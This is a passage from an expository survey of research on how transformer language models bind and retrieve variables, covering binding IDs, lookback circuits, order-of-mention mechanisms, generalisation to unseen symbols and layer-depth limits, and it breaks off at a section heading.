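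They also found an exception in a multiple-choice task, where the prompt listed options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before a film review to classify. Tulu-13b, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, stored each option's letter directly at the end of the option's text. Replacing the activity there with activity from a prompt with the letters swapped was almost enough to reverse the answers. This *direct binding* is closer to what Wu and colleagues found in their small transformer, where one position held both a variable's name and its value.

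### Fetching the value of x

Binding IDs describe what the vectors contain, but not which parts of a model use them to fetch a value. Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, looked for those parts in LLaMA-13B, which has 1,600 attention heads and 40 MLPs (the components that process each position separately). They gave the model two-digit values for x and y and asked it to complete x + y or x − y.

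They searched for a small set of components that meets two conditions. Replacing the components' activity with activity from a problem with a different x should change the answer to that problem's answer. Replacing it with activity from a problem with the other operation should leave the answer unchanged. The second condition rules out components that hold the finished result, which, unlike the value of x, depends on the operation.

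The search chose nine heads, all in layers 11 to 19, and one later MLP. On new problems, a different x had the predicted effect in 84 per cent of cases, and a different operation left the answer unchanged in 82 per cent. With the same components, the figures for multiplication were 84 and 91 per cent, although the search had used only addition and subtraction. When Davies and colleagues dropped the condition about the operation, the search chose ten MLPs, mostly in late layers, and a different operation left the answer unchanged in only 11 per cent of cases.

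A few heads retrieve the value of x for several kinds of sum, as one would expect if the model used a general operation. But the evidence is limited, because the test set had 90 examples, only the first digit of the answer counted, and the search covered only the last position in the text. The search therefore shows where the value of x arrives, but not how the model had linked that value to x.

### Order of mention

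Word order limits what information a binding ID can contain. In the phrase "a green square", the model reads "green" before "square", so the ID at "green" cannot depend on the shape, though it can depend on green being the first colour in the text.

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found that several model families represent the order in which a text mentions entities. Each of their texts described seven objects in seven boxes and ended with a question about one box. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the vectors for the boxes in the questions lined up along a single direction, in the order the boxes had been mentioned. This direction belongs to a *low-rank subspace*, a small set of directions within the much larger residual stream.

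They then pushed the vector for the first box, Box Z, along that direction in equal steps. Box Z held the coffee.

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object that many places after the coffee | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Llama2-7B's answer | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The one miss, at the third step, is consistent with a continuous scale on which each place in the list covers a range of values, so a step can end in the same range as the previous one. Adding filler words at the start of the text moved every box to a later token position but barely changed the boxes' values along the direction, so the scale does not measure distance in tokens.

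This is consistent with position independence. Feng and Steinhardt changed a vector's apparent position, but the order mark is part of the vector and moves with it. When each entity has one attribute and the two always appear together, a binding ID and an order mark coincide.

Two years later the same group extended the idea to several attributes per person in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026). They used texts in which, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the vectors for the cities formed a grid. One direction stood for the person and another for the relation, so "Berlin" was in the cell for the second person and the second relation. Shifting the representation of the relation in the question made the city in the neighbouring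 cell a more probable answer.

They also tested whether stereotypes distort such marks. In one text, the CEO lives in Canada and the person living in Canada is female. From the vector at "female", they could identify which of the two people the word described. This worked in 94 per cent of texts that went against a stereotype and 95 per cent of those that fitted one. If the representation were based on familiar associations, accuracy should have been much lower on texts with a female CEO.

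### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model gets from such marks to an answer. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to answer what Carla believes the cup contains.

They call the basic operation a *lookback*. The model makes two copies of a piece of information, such as "second drink". One copy, the *address*, sits beside the content that the model may need later, the *payload*. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to the position where the model must answer. There the pointer supplies an attention head's query and the address supplies a matching key, so the head dereferences the pointer by retrieving the payload.

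Answering the question about Carla takes two lookbacks:

| | Pointer at the end of the question | Address | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding lookback | second character, second object | same marks, stored at "coffee" | "second drink" |
| Answer lookback | second drink | same mark, stored at "coffee" | the word "coffee" |

This indirect method makes sense because the model reads the story before the question, so it can only label the contents at first and look up the answer after it reads the question.

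To test this, Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story with the two sentences in the opposite order and new drinks, so that the right answer, tea, came first. They copied the vector at the last position from this story into the original one. From layer 56 of Llama-3-70B onwards, the answer changed from coffee to tea, so the vector there already contained the drink. Between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to beer.

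Beer is the wrong answer for both stories, but it is the first drink in the original story, so a pointer that means "first drink" would retrieve it there. If the model simply carried the right word forward, we would not expect this answer. The experiments used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so they explain only its correct answers.

A third lookback appears when the text adds that Carla can see what Bob does. The model gives that sentence its own ID, and a later pointer to the sentence retrieves information about Bob, apparently his order mark. Models can therefore use the same operation both to recall what a character knows and to update it.

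### Twenty pairs instead of two

These stories contain only two people. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used up to 20 groups of items and found that order of mention was no longer enough. They tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine were tested on two tasks, and two of the models were tested on ten.

Their method again copies the vector at the last position from one text into another. Take this pair:

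```
original:  Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea.
           What does Tim love?
second:    Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea.
           What does Ann love?
```

Without any intervention, the answer to the original question is tea. After the copy, the answer depends on what the vector carries.

| Mechanism | What the vector carries | Answer in the original text |
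|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second person" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

The reflexive mechanism helps a model answer a question such as "Who loves tea?" after reading that Tim loves tea. Because the model reads "Tim" before "tea", it can't record at Tim's position what he loves, so it can't find him by searching for "tea" there. It can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at the position of "tea". To answer the question, the model retrieves that pointer and uses it to attend back to the name.

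The vector in the last row holds a pointer to the answer, "pie", rather than the word itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by changing the second text's answer to "cod", which does not occur in the original text. The model did not answer "cod", so the vector must have held a pointer that matched nothing in the original text. When they copied the vector one layer later, the model did answer "cod", because by then it had retrieved the word.

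With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group, but it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers when it pointed to a group in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the one it pointed to. The lexical mechanism took over for questions about the last item in a group, and the reflexive mechanism for questions about the first. Both contributed when the item was in between.

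They fitted a formula to these results. If the three mechanisms point to groups *p*, *l* and *r*, then

score of group *i* = w_pos · N(*i*; *p*, σ) + w_lex · [*i* = *l*] + w_ref · [*i* = *r*].

N is a bell curve centred on *p*, and its width σ is greatest for groups in the middle. A bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, and the lexical and reflexive weights also vary with the group. For the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, the formula's predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the real ones, where 1 means identical. Putting all the probability on group *p* scored 0.44, which is worse than giving all groups the same probability (0.50), because the model's real answers were spread across groups.

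The 20 per cent figure does not measure accuracy, because the experiment makes the mechanisms point to different groups, whereas in ordinary text they all point to the same one. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position and one of the other mechanisms point to the same group, the model consistently chose that group.

Position probably fails in the middle of a list because the representations of the middle groups are too close together. Feng and Steinhardt found that accuracy drops to about chance when two binding IDs are too close together. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained classifiers to read a group's place from the model's vectors, and the middle groups overlapped more as the number of groups grew. GPT-2 small's pointer had a similar limit of about nine or ten objects. Padding short lists with filler to the length of 20-group lists made little difference, so the number of items seems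 to matter more than the length of the text.

With about 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became imprecise for most of the first half of the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may be why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) adds support by finding separate subspaces for order and for the word itself in the queries and keys of attention heads.

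### Training on images

The balance between these mechanisms depends on training. *Seeing to Generalize* trained a 12-layer transformer on texts that list coloured shapes, such as a red circle and a green triangle, and then assign an item to each shape, as in "the circle is item a". To find the item that goes with red, the model has to get from red to the circle, and then from the circle to item a. It learned to do this perfectly for up to eight shapes, but averaged only 37.2 per cent accuracy on longer lists.

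The model had learned to match positions in the lists. It found the position of "red" in the list of shapes, separately found the position of each shape named later, and picked the item whose position matched, without ever combining "red" with "circle".

The researchers then continued training on pictures of the shapes, still with at most eight shapes in each, before mixing text back in. Accuracy on longer texts rose to 69.5 per cent, and interventions showed that the model now mostly used the lexical mechanism, which they call symbolic. It copied the colour to the shape's position and matched by content. Their explanation is that a red circle can be anywhere in a picture, so its location doesn't help predict the answer.

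Images also expose a model to longer sequences, which alone might explain the gain. To test this, the researchers trained a text-only model with meaningless tokens between the pairs. It reached 57.5 per cent while still relying mostly on position, so longer sequences account for part of the improvement. Images and meaningless tokens together gave 83.6 per cent.

Released models show a similar but less consistent pattern. The table gives the ratio of the symbolic mechanism's strength to the positional mechanism's strength for Qwen models and their versions trained on images.

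| Generation | Text model | Version with image training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.82 | 2.46 |

Only Qwen 3 shows a large change, and the two versions of a model may differ in more than their exposure to images. Image training doesn't remove order marks either. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed five such models a row or column of three objects and asked for the colour or identity of the object next to a given one. The models used the object's place in the arrangement to find the answer, and this information came mainly from the part of the model that processes the image. But the questions were about place, so using position was appropriate rather than a shortcut.

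### Does marking by order count as binding?

An experiment by Dai and colleagues (2024) suggests that matching order marks do not show that the model has registered a relation. They rewrote the texts so that an apple and Box E both appeared, without stating that the apple was in the box. The order marks of the two still matched almost as well as before. Dai and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly encodes order.

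But a memory address doesn't express a relation either. A computer may give x cell 104 only because x was the first variable in the program, yet this still counts as binding because the computer uses the same address to store the value and to retrieve it. The interventions show that models use order marks in this way, since changing a mark changes the answer even when the words stay the same. The marks also work for arbitrary names and objects, as Marcus requires of an operation over variables.

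What matters more, I would argue, is how the marks get assigned.

A computer links x to its value through a shared memory cell because it is programmed to. A model that only matched boxes to objects by their order of mention would pair the first box with the first object, regardless of which object was actually in it. A good test would be a text that introduces an apple and a bell, then Boxes E and F, and only then states that the bell is in Box E, because a model that relied on order would put the apple there.

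The 2026 experiments by Dai and colleagues come closest to such a test. The later descriptions gave the same relations as the first person's description, but in a different order. The relation marks largely kept the numbering from the first description, so they depended on what the text said about each city as well as on the city's position in the text. This is better evidence of binding than the lists of boxes provide, although it concerns the marks for relations and not those for people.

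The lexical mechanism is a clearer case, because it uses a name to find its attribute, wherever the pair is in the list. These experiments don't test either mechanism on rebinding, because no text replaces an attribute with a new one.

### What size has to do with it

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model, and exchanging the IDs worked more reliably as models grew. Pythia models of different sizes trained on the same text, so this comparison isolates size better than the one between GPT-2 and GPT-3. This result counts against Marcus's view that scale only adds associations. However, the comparison used the capital cities task, which a small model will fail if it hasn't learned the capital of Thailand, however well it binds.

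Wu and colleagues' small transformer showed that a model doesn't have to be large to bind variables. Among pretrained models, Gemma-2-2B combines the same three mechanisms as models more than thirty times as large. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the positional mechanism became more effective in larger Qwen models, so greater size doesn't necessarily favour looking things up by name. Training can also shift the balance between these mechanisms without a larger language model. On a text-only retrieval task, Qwen3-8B scored 62.6 per cent and its version with image training scored 76.0 per cent.

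## Variable names the model has never seen

The names of people and cities and the letters in these experiments were tokens common in the models' training data, and T5's test letters were new only to the task. In the strictest test, a model learns a rule with one set of symbols and must apply it to tokens that, like Marcus's "blicket", appeared nowhere in its training.

### Template tasks

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Reason with Abstract Symbols?*, defined a family of such tests and proved which networks can pass them. A *template* is a string that contains fixed tokens and *wildcards*, written here as Greek letters. A *substitution* replaces each wildcard with a token. Different wildcards get different tokens, none of which may already occur in the template. One task uses two templates:

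```
α=1; β=-1; print(α)    answer +1
α=1; β=-1; print(β)    answer -1
```

The training programs use lower-case variable names, as in `a=1; b=-1; print(a)`, and the test programs use upper-case ones. A simpler task is to decide whether two symbols are the same. The answer is +1 for the template αα and −1 for αβ. A model trained on AA, BB, AB and BA must then judge CC and CD.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a fully connected network, the kind without attention that Marcus used, fails these tests however much data it gets, if it is trained by standard methods. Marcus was therefore right about such networks. The reason is easiest to see in an extremely wide network where only the last layer learns. To compute its output for a new string, the network multiplies each training example's similarity to that string by a learned weight, then adds up the results. In a fully connected network,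 similarity depends only on the number of positions where the two strings have the same token. CC and CD share no token with any training string, so the network gives both the same answer, although the correct answers are opposite.

Attention also compares the places *within* a string. In these grids, 1 means that two places hold the same token:

```
     C  C            C  D
C    1  1       C    1  0
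C    1  1       D    0  1
```

AA produces the same grid as CC, and AB the same grid as CD, so a rule learned from the grids also applies to new symbols. Training never adjusted the vector for C, but a head can still compare that vector with itself, as long as the vectors for C and D differ. Marcus's point about untrained connections therefore doesn't rule out this kind of generalisation.

The proof for transformers covers any finite set of templates that don't overlap, but it assumes a model with one attention layer and unlimited width, in which only the final layer is trained and all other weights stay random. In experiments, fully trained two-layer transformers also generalised to new symbols, though they needed a lot of data for such simple tasks.

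Boix-Adserà and colleagues cut the training data needed by about a factor of ten by adding one trainable number to each head. A standard head compares two positions only after its query and key matrices have transformed their vectors. The new number multiplies the plain dot product of the two vectors, which is high when the tokens are the same, and the result is added to the head's usual score. Some heads in pretrained GPT-2 already have weights that resemble this addition, which may be why the pretrained model learned to tell αβα from αββ better than an untrained copy did.

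### How many examples and how many names

For a model that trains on *n* examples, the theorem bounds the error on new symbols by

C·√(log(1/δ)/*n*) + C·√(1/ρ),

where δ is a small probability that the bound fails, C is a constant that depends on the task, and ρ measures the diversity of the symbols. If every program draws two names from *m* equally likely ones, ρ is *m*/2. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many examples and four times as many names. More examples with the same few names leave the second term unchanged. In the experiments, the alphabet always had as many tokens as there were training examples, so they don't show which of the two helped.

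Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, explain why having few names is harmful when the possible answers are fixed. Two training examples *collide* if they happen to share a symbol. Collisions create coincidences that a model can learn from. If most programs that contain `k` have the answer +1, for instance, the model may learn to associate `k` with +1. The chance that two programs with two names each will collide is

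(4*m* − 6) / (*m*(*m* − 1)),

which is 38 per cent with 10 names, 15 per cent with 26 and 0.4 per cent with 1,000.

The pattern of collisions matters as well as their number. Two data sets can use every name equally often and contain the same number of collisions, yet one may lead to worse generalisation because its collisions are concentrated on a few examples or certain pairs of templates. Collisions can also cancel out, since an αβα example and an αββ example that share their first symbol can have the opposite effect on the classifier to a pair that shares the second.

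Guan and Bradic therefore give a condition instead of a fixed number of examples. They imagine a classifier that sees only the templates, and ask by what margin it would choose the right answer. The real classifier gets new symbols right if this margin is larger than the disturbance from collisions. The examples must also cover every template, but that takes little data. With two equally common templates and 100 examples, the chance that either template makes up less than a quarter of the data is below 0.4 per cent. In tasks this simple, performance is more likely to be limited by the variety of names. The theory assumes that only the last layer learns, so it can't be used to predict how much data a full language model needs.

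### Writing a new symbol

The task becomes harder when the answer is itself a new symbol:

```
α="γ"; β="δ"; print(α)    answer γ
```

Transformers can struggle to learn to copy even a single unseen token. A standard attention head could copy any token if its value and output matrices together returned each vector unchanged. But Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that training does not move a very wide model towards this solution, at least in the early stages and with a single attention layer.

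Training on a token with vector *v* changes the head's weights roughly by a multiple of *v* times itself, which helps only with tokens whose vectors overlap with *v*. If *n* training tokens have random unit vectors in *d* dimensions, a rough estimate is that training raises the score for copying a familiar token by 1 + *n*/*d* and the score for copying a new one by only *n*/*d*. With 100 training tokens, the new token's score rises about 60 per cent as much as a familiar one's when *d* is 64, but only about 2 per cent as much when *d* is 4,096. In the experiments, wider models did copy new tokens worse. This weak transfer to new tokens is close to what Marcus called training independence.

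The proposed remedy gives each head a second trainable number, which sets how much of the attended vector is added directly to the head's output. The head can then pass on whatever token it attends to, even one the model has never seen. Adding both numbers to every head of a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 takes only 288 parameters. The change also slightly improved the model's prediction of Wikipedia text, lowering perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token) from 16.83 to 16.40 on the larger of two datasets.

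### When new names become indistinguishable

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, found that this remedy is not enough when a problem contains several new symbols. They trained 10-layer transformers with 60 to 75 million parameters on logic problems such as:

```
Rules: If A and B then C. If B then A.
Facts: B.
Query: C?
```

The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Here it derives A from B, then C from A and B, and answers yes. Each problem has up to 40 rules and up to 20 symbols, each of which is a single token. The researchers kept 100 tokens out of training for the tests.

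A standard transformer failed when even one symbol was new. It had learned never to write the new token, so its reasoning left the token out or replaced it with a familiar one. Most of its mistakes were answering "no" when the correct answer was "yes".

Lazić and colleagues then added *copy attention*, a variant of the earlier remedy that uses separate heads to feed the original embeddings of the attended tokens into the final output. This helped when only the query symbol was new. Models trained on 600, 2,400 or 9,600 symbols all handled such problems early in training, but only the one trained on 9,600 kept the ability. When every symbol was new, copy attention failed however many symbols the model had trained on.

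The reason appears to be *embedding collapse*. A model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token by comparing its final vector with that token's output vector, or *unembedding*. These models use the same vectors to represent input tokens. At each step, training lowers the scores of all tokens except the right one. An unseen token is never the right one, so training pushes the vectors of all unseen tokens in nearly the same direction.

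Suppose two such tokens start with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). If training adds (−3, −3) to both, the vectors become (−2, −3) and (−3, −2), and their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.92.

Weight decay, a standard part of training that steadily shrinks the weights, can also bring the vectors closer together. Lazić and colleagues prove that, for ordinary gradient descent,

new distance ≤ (1 − ηλ + η*r*²*p*) × old distance,

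where η is the learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay, *r* the maximum length of the model's final vector, and *p* the highest probability the model gives either token on any training example. Once the model has learned almost never to predict unseen tokens, *p* is close to zero and the distance shrinks at every step.

But their models' embeddings also collapsed when λ was zero, so weight decay can't be the only cause. The shared push may explain the rest of the collapse, and it is less destructive. In the example above, the difference between the two vectors is (1, −1) before and after the push, so a sufficiently sensitive head could still tell the tokens apart.

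The researchers tried to prevent the collapse by freezing all embeddings at their random starting values or resetting them every 100 steps. The table shows how the models handled new symbols.

| Embeddings | Standard model | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained as usual | Fails | Can handle one new symbol, fails when all are new |
| Frozen | Works | Works better |
| Reset throughout training | Works with enough training symbols | Works |
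| Reset only for the first 10,000 steps | Fails once the resets stop | Works, except with the fewest training symbols |

In the last row, the embeddings of unseen tokens collapsed again after the resets stopped, reaching a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but the model with copy attention could still distinguish them. Collapse therefore makes the task harder but not always impossible.

Freezing embeddings is a poor solution for a general language model, because embeddings also store what words mean. Small models trained on web text with frozen embeddings predicted that text considerably worse. Copy attention slightly improved prediction.

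Google's open Gemma 3 models allow a test outside the laboratory because their vocabulary includes 99 tokens deliberately left unused. In the smallest model, which has a billion parameters, these tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. The collapse was much weaker in the three larger models, where the average for unused tokens was between 0.23 and 0.33.

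Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems. It reached about 90 per cent accuracy in under 500 steps when the symbols were adjectives or letters, but took about 5,000 when they were the unused tokens. Collapse may explain the delay, but so may the rest of the network's lack of training on these tokens. Giving the tokens new random vectors before fine-tuning would help separate the two explanations.

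### Building in renaming invariance

The success of frozen embeddings shows that a standard transformer can work with new symbols, so these failures come more from training than from a limit on what the architecture can compute. But the architecture doesn't guarantee that the model will treat all names alike, because each token has its own trained vector.

Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, built a transformer with renaming invariance. It makes one copy of the input, called a *stream*, for each variable name. For the formula "a and not b", the streams are:

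```
stream for a:    THIS and not OTHER
stream for b:    OTHER and not THIS
```

The same weights process every stream. The streams exchange information through an average in which each name's position keeps the vector from its own stream. The score for writing `a` comes from the stream for `a`, and the scores for ordinary tokens are averages over all streams.

If we swap the names a and b, the two streams trade places, but the calculation within each stays the same. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so whatever the weights are, the model's answer to the renamed formula is exactly its original answer with the names swapped. A new name needs another stream but no new embedding, so embedding collapse can't affect it.

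Işık and Li trained the symbol-invariant model to find truth values that make a logical formula true. The training formulas had at most five symbols, and the model was 95.05 per cent accurate on a test set with up to ten. When they renamed the training data so that the symbols always first appeared in the same order in the answers, an ordinary transformer's accuracy fell from 95.62 to 41.57 per cent, while the symbol-invariant model reached 98.03 per cent. Another baseline with ordinary learned embeddings, which appears to give symbols random names during training, reached 93.85 per cent. More varied training data can therefore provide most of the special architecture's accuracy benefit, though without guaranteeing symbol invariance.

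They compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on how consistently it answers when the symbols change. For each formula, they tried every renaming, translated the answers back and counted the different ones:

consistency = 1 − (different answers − 1) / (renamings − 1).

The symbol-invariant model scored 100 per cent, as its design guarantees. With five symbols there are 120 renamings, and GPT-5.2 scored 1.03 per cent, so nearly every renaming gave a different answer. But 99.73 per cent of its answers on the ordinary test set were correct. A formula can have many solutions, and GPT-5.2 might have varied its answers even if the names had stayed the same. The low score therefore shows that it lacks strict renaming invariance, but doesn't show that it confuses the symbols. On a second task, with formulas about events over time, GPT-5.2 was 81.45 per cent accurate and the symbol-invariant model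 90.47 per cent.

The compute needed for attention grows in proportion to the number of names, and Işık and Li consider it too much for programs with hundreds of local variables. Someone also has to specify which tokens are interchangeable names. And since the streams come from the input, the model can't invent a name, which writing code often requires.

### Familiar symbols with new meanings

A familiar token can take on a new meaning in each sequence. *In-Context Algebra* tests this with *groups*, sets of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. One example is adding hours on a clock. If the clock has three hours, the symbols p, q and r might stand for 0, 1 and 2, so that qq = r because 1 + 1 = 2. In the next sequence, p might stand for 2 or belong to a different group. The model sees up to 200 facts like qq = r, written with only 16 symbols, and predicts the answer to another.

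A four-layer transformer learned to do this almost perfectly when given enough facts. It also succeeded when the sequence contained neither the fact in question nor its reverse (rq for qr), and on eight-element groups that were absent from its training data. It could not have stored the answers in its embeddings, because no symbol had a fixed meaning.

Training on such data favours rules that ignore the symbols' identities. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, prove a version of this for attention-only transformers. If consistently renaming the tokens always produces equally valid data, a model that starts with weights built from operations such as "find the same token" keeps weights of this kind throughout training. Models with other starting weights also developed such weights in their experiments, but they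 do not prove that this happens.

The model in *In-Context Algebra* uses three strategies besides repeating a fact it has already read. The examples use the three-hour clock.

| Strategy | Known facts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Commutative copying | rq = p | qr = p |
| Identity recognition | qp = q | p changes nothing, so rp = r |
| Closure-based cancellation | qp = q, qq = r | qr is neither q nor r, so it must be p |

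The first strategy can fail because the order of the elements matters in some groups. In more than 97 per cent of cases, the copying head raised the score of the symbol it attended to, even when that symbol was the wrong answer. For identity recognition, one head raises the scores of both symbols in the question, and another lowers the score of the identity symbol. For cancellation, the model tracks which symbols belong to the same group and rules out those that other facts have already used up. Causal interventions supported this account. When the researchers replaced the part of the model's activity that seemed to hold the set of possible symbols, the answer changed as predicted in 99.8 per cent of cases.

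The model scored between 97 and 100 per cent on sequences designed to require either copying or one of the three strategies in the table. It scored only 60 per cent on sequences that required chaining facts together, for example deriving rr = q from qq = r, qr = p and qp = q. This ability also developed last. Chaining is the part of the task most like following several assignments in a program, so the near-perfect overall accuracy is little evidence of how well the model would follow long chains of variables.

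### Are names in real code ever unseen?

Variable names in code are usually more like the symbols in *In-Context Algebra* than unseen tokens. The word `count` is familiar, but its value depends on the program. The tokeniser splits an invented name such as `zorvex_total` into fragments that almost certainly occurred in training. The name is then a new sequence of familiar tokens, so embedding collapse is not the problem.

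In a small additional experiment, Lazić and colleagues built symbols from the 26 letters of the alphabet, with each letter as one token. Models handled new combinations well if the combinations were no longer than those in training, but did worse with ones even one token longer, and some models cut the names short. Models trained on symbols of up to four or five letters also had more trouble with longer symbols when two began with the same letters, which suggests that `customer_address_old` and `customer_address_new` could be harder to keep apart than x and y.

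Some released models have tokens they never saw in training. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined 291 repositories of open models and found that 67 contained tokens that ordinary text can produce but whose input vectors had shrunk almost to zero, a sign that the tokens never occurred in pretraining. OLMoE-1B-7B had 251 near-zero vectors, and none of their tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens from its training data.

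Liu and colleagues' examples are mostly fragments of words in less common languages and markers for chat messages. One model had unseen code fragments, such as `});` followed by part of a Windows line ending, but this is punctuation, not a variable name. The survey found no unseen tokens in models that use one table for input and output, but its search for near-zero vectors misses them because a shared table keeps their vectors at a normal length. Gemma 3, for example, has a shared table and 99 unused tokens.

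Models may also confuse rare tokens with one another. *TIDE* (2026) reports that pairs of tokens with poorly trained embeddings remained almost indistinguishable through most layers of a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The problem was worst for number tokens, so it may affect the values in a program more than the variable names.

When renaming variables in ordinary code changes a model's answers, unseen tokens are an unlikely cause. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two coding models on descriptions of computer hardware. With neutral variable names, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B failed on 10.2 per cent of the cases it had previously answered correctly, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite failed on 19.5 per cent. But Qwen's overall accuracy fell by only one point, and DeepSeek's rose by nearly ten, because the models also corrected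 some of their earlier mistakes. If the models had struggled to represent the new names, their results should mostly have got worse. It seems more likely that the original names carried associations that helped the models in some cases and misled them in others.

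## What a fixed number of layers can and cannot compute about variables

Most of the trouble with unseen names came from training. A model can also fail because a program needs more successive steps than the model has layers, and no training removes that limit. Long chains of assignments and programs that keep swapping the contents of five variables show where the limit lies.

### Following a chain by doubling

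In this program, it takes eight hops to get from h to its value:

```
a = 5
b = a
c = b
d = c
e = d
f = e
g = f
h = g
print h
```

A model that follows one hop per layer needs eight layers for this. A model that updates all the lines in parallel can use fewer. Suppose an early layer has stored, at the end of each line, the name on the left and whatever is on the right. Wherever the stored right side is a name, each later layer looks up the line that defines that name and replaces the name with the right side currently stored for that line.

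| Line | At the start | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a = 5` | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| `b = a` | a | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| `c = b` | b | a | 5 | 5 |
| `d = c` | c | b | 5 | 5 |
| `e = d` | d | c | a | 5 |
| `f = e` | e | d | b | 5 |
| `g = f` | f | e | c | 5 |
| `h = g` | g | f | d | 5 |

The line for h initially holds g. In the first layer, it looks up g's line and copies the f stored there. In the second, it looks up f's line, which the first layer changed from e to d, so h advances two hops at once. In the third, it looks up d's line, which already holds 5, and advances four hops. After *L* such layers, a line has covered 2^*L* hops, so eight hops take three layers and a thousand take ten. The model needs another layer or so at the start to store the records, and one at the end to answer `print h`.

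Rebinding complicates only the start of the computation. If a program assigns x twice, the line `y = x` refers to the latest assignment to x above it. The model can resolve this once, by replacing each name on the right with the number of the line it refers to. In the four-line program, line 2 then points to line 1 even if a later line reassigns x, and the doubling proceeds without names. A line number in an *n*-line program takes about log₂ *n* bits, so each position has to hold slightly more information as programs grow.

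### Setting the weights by hand

To find out whether a transformer's weights can carry out a procedure like this, researchers can write the weights themselves. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed a programming language for this purpose, RASP, with two operations that together describe an attention head. *Select* marks, for each position, the positions that meet a condition, and *aggregate* averages the values at those positions.

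The online appendices to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) explain how RASP reverses the string "abcde". In the first layer, every position attends equally to all five positions and averages the numbers 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The average is 0.2, and its reciprocal is the string's length, 5. Each position then subtracts 1 and its own number, counting from 0, from the length, which gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. In the second layer, each position attends to the position with the resulting number and copies its letter.

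One layer of doubling would look like this in RASP:

```
match = select(variable, held, ==)
held  = aggregate(match, held)
```

The first line finds the line that defines the held name, and the second copies what that line holds. Another rule is needed so that lines already holding a number keep it.

The Tracr compiler turns a subset of RASP programs into transformer weights. It gives each program variable its own directions in the residual stream, orthogonal to those of every other variable. In Smolensky's 1990 scheme, this orthogonality allows each value to be read without intrusion from the others.

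Smolensky and colleagues built their own compiler for rules that each have a condition and an action. Every token position holds a set of named registers, for example one for the symbol and one for its position. A rule can check several registers at once and change the contents of others. The compiler turns the rules into numerical weights, and Smolensky and colleagues call the result an existence proof. Their language also allows the same layers to run repeatedly, which a standard transformer doesn't do.

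These constructions show that attention and weights can carry out operations over variables, though Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly call each one a classical machine built from network parts. The constructions do not show that training would produce such weights.

### How many layers a chain needs

Doubling shows that a few layers are enough for a long chain, but a better method might need even fewer. To study this, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) compared transformers with groups of computers that work in parallel. As Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) explain in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, the input is spread over many machines, each with far too little memory to hold all of it. In every round, each machine can do any computation on the data it holds and then exchange a limited amount of data with the others. A transformer can carry out a procedure of *R* rounds with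 a number of layers proportional to *R*, and the machines can simulate *L* layers in a number of rounds proportional to *L*. A task that needs many rounds therefore needs many layers.

Sanford and colleagues applied this to a *k*-hop version of the induction task, in which the model repeats an induction head's lookup *k* times, each time starting from the token it has just found. About log₂ *k* layers are enough, and for long chains the number of layers has to grow in proportion to log *k* if two assumptions hold. The first is an unproved conjecture that the parallel machines need a logarithmic number of rounds to tell one large ring of connected points from two rings of half the size. The second is that the model's width stays well below the length of the text, since a model wide enough to collect the whole text at one position could do the whole computation there.

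*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a transformer whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length can determine whether two nodes in a graph are connected and can track any system with a fixed number of states. The result applies to transformers that repeat a block of layers and whose numerical precision grows slowly with the input length.

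### Swapping five variables

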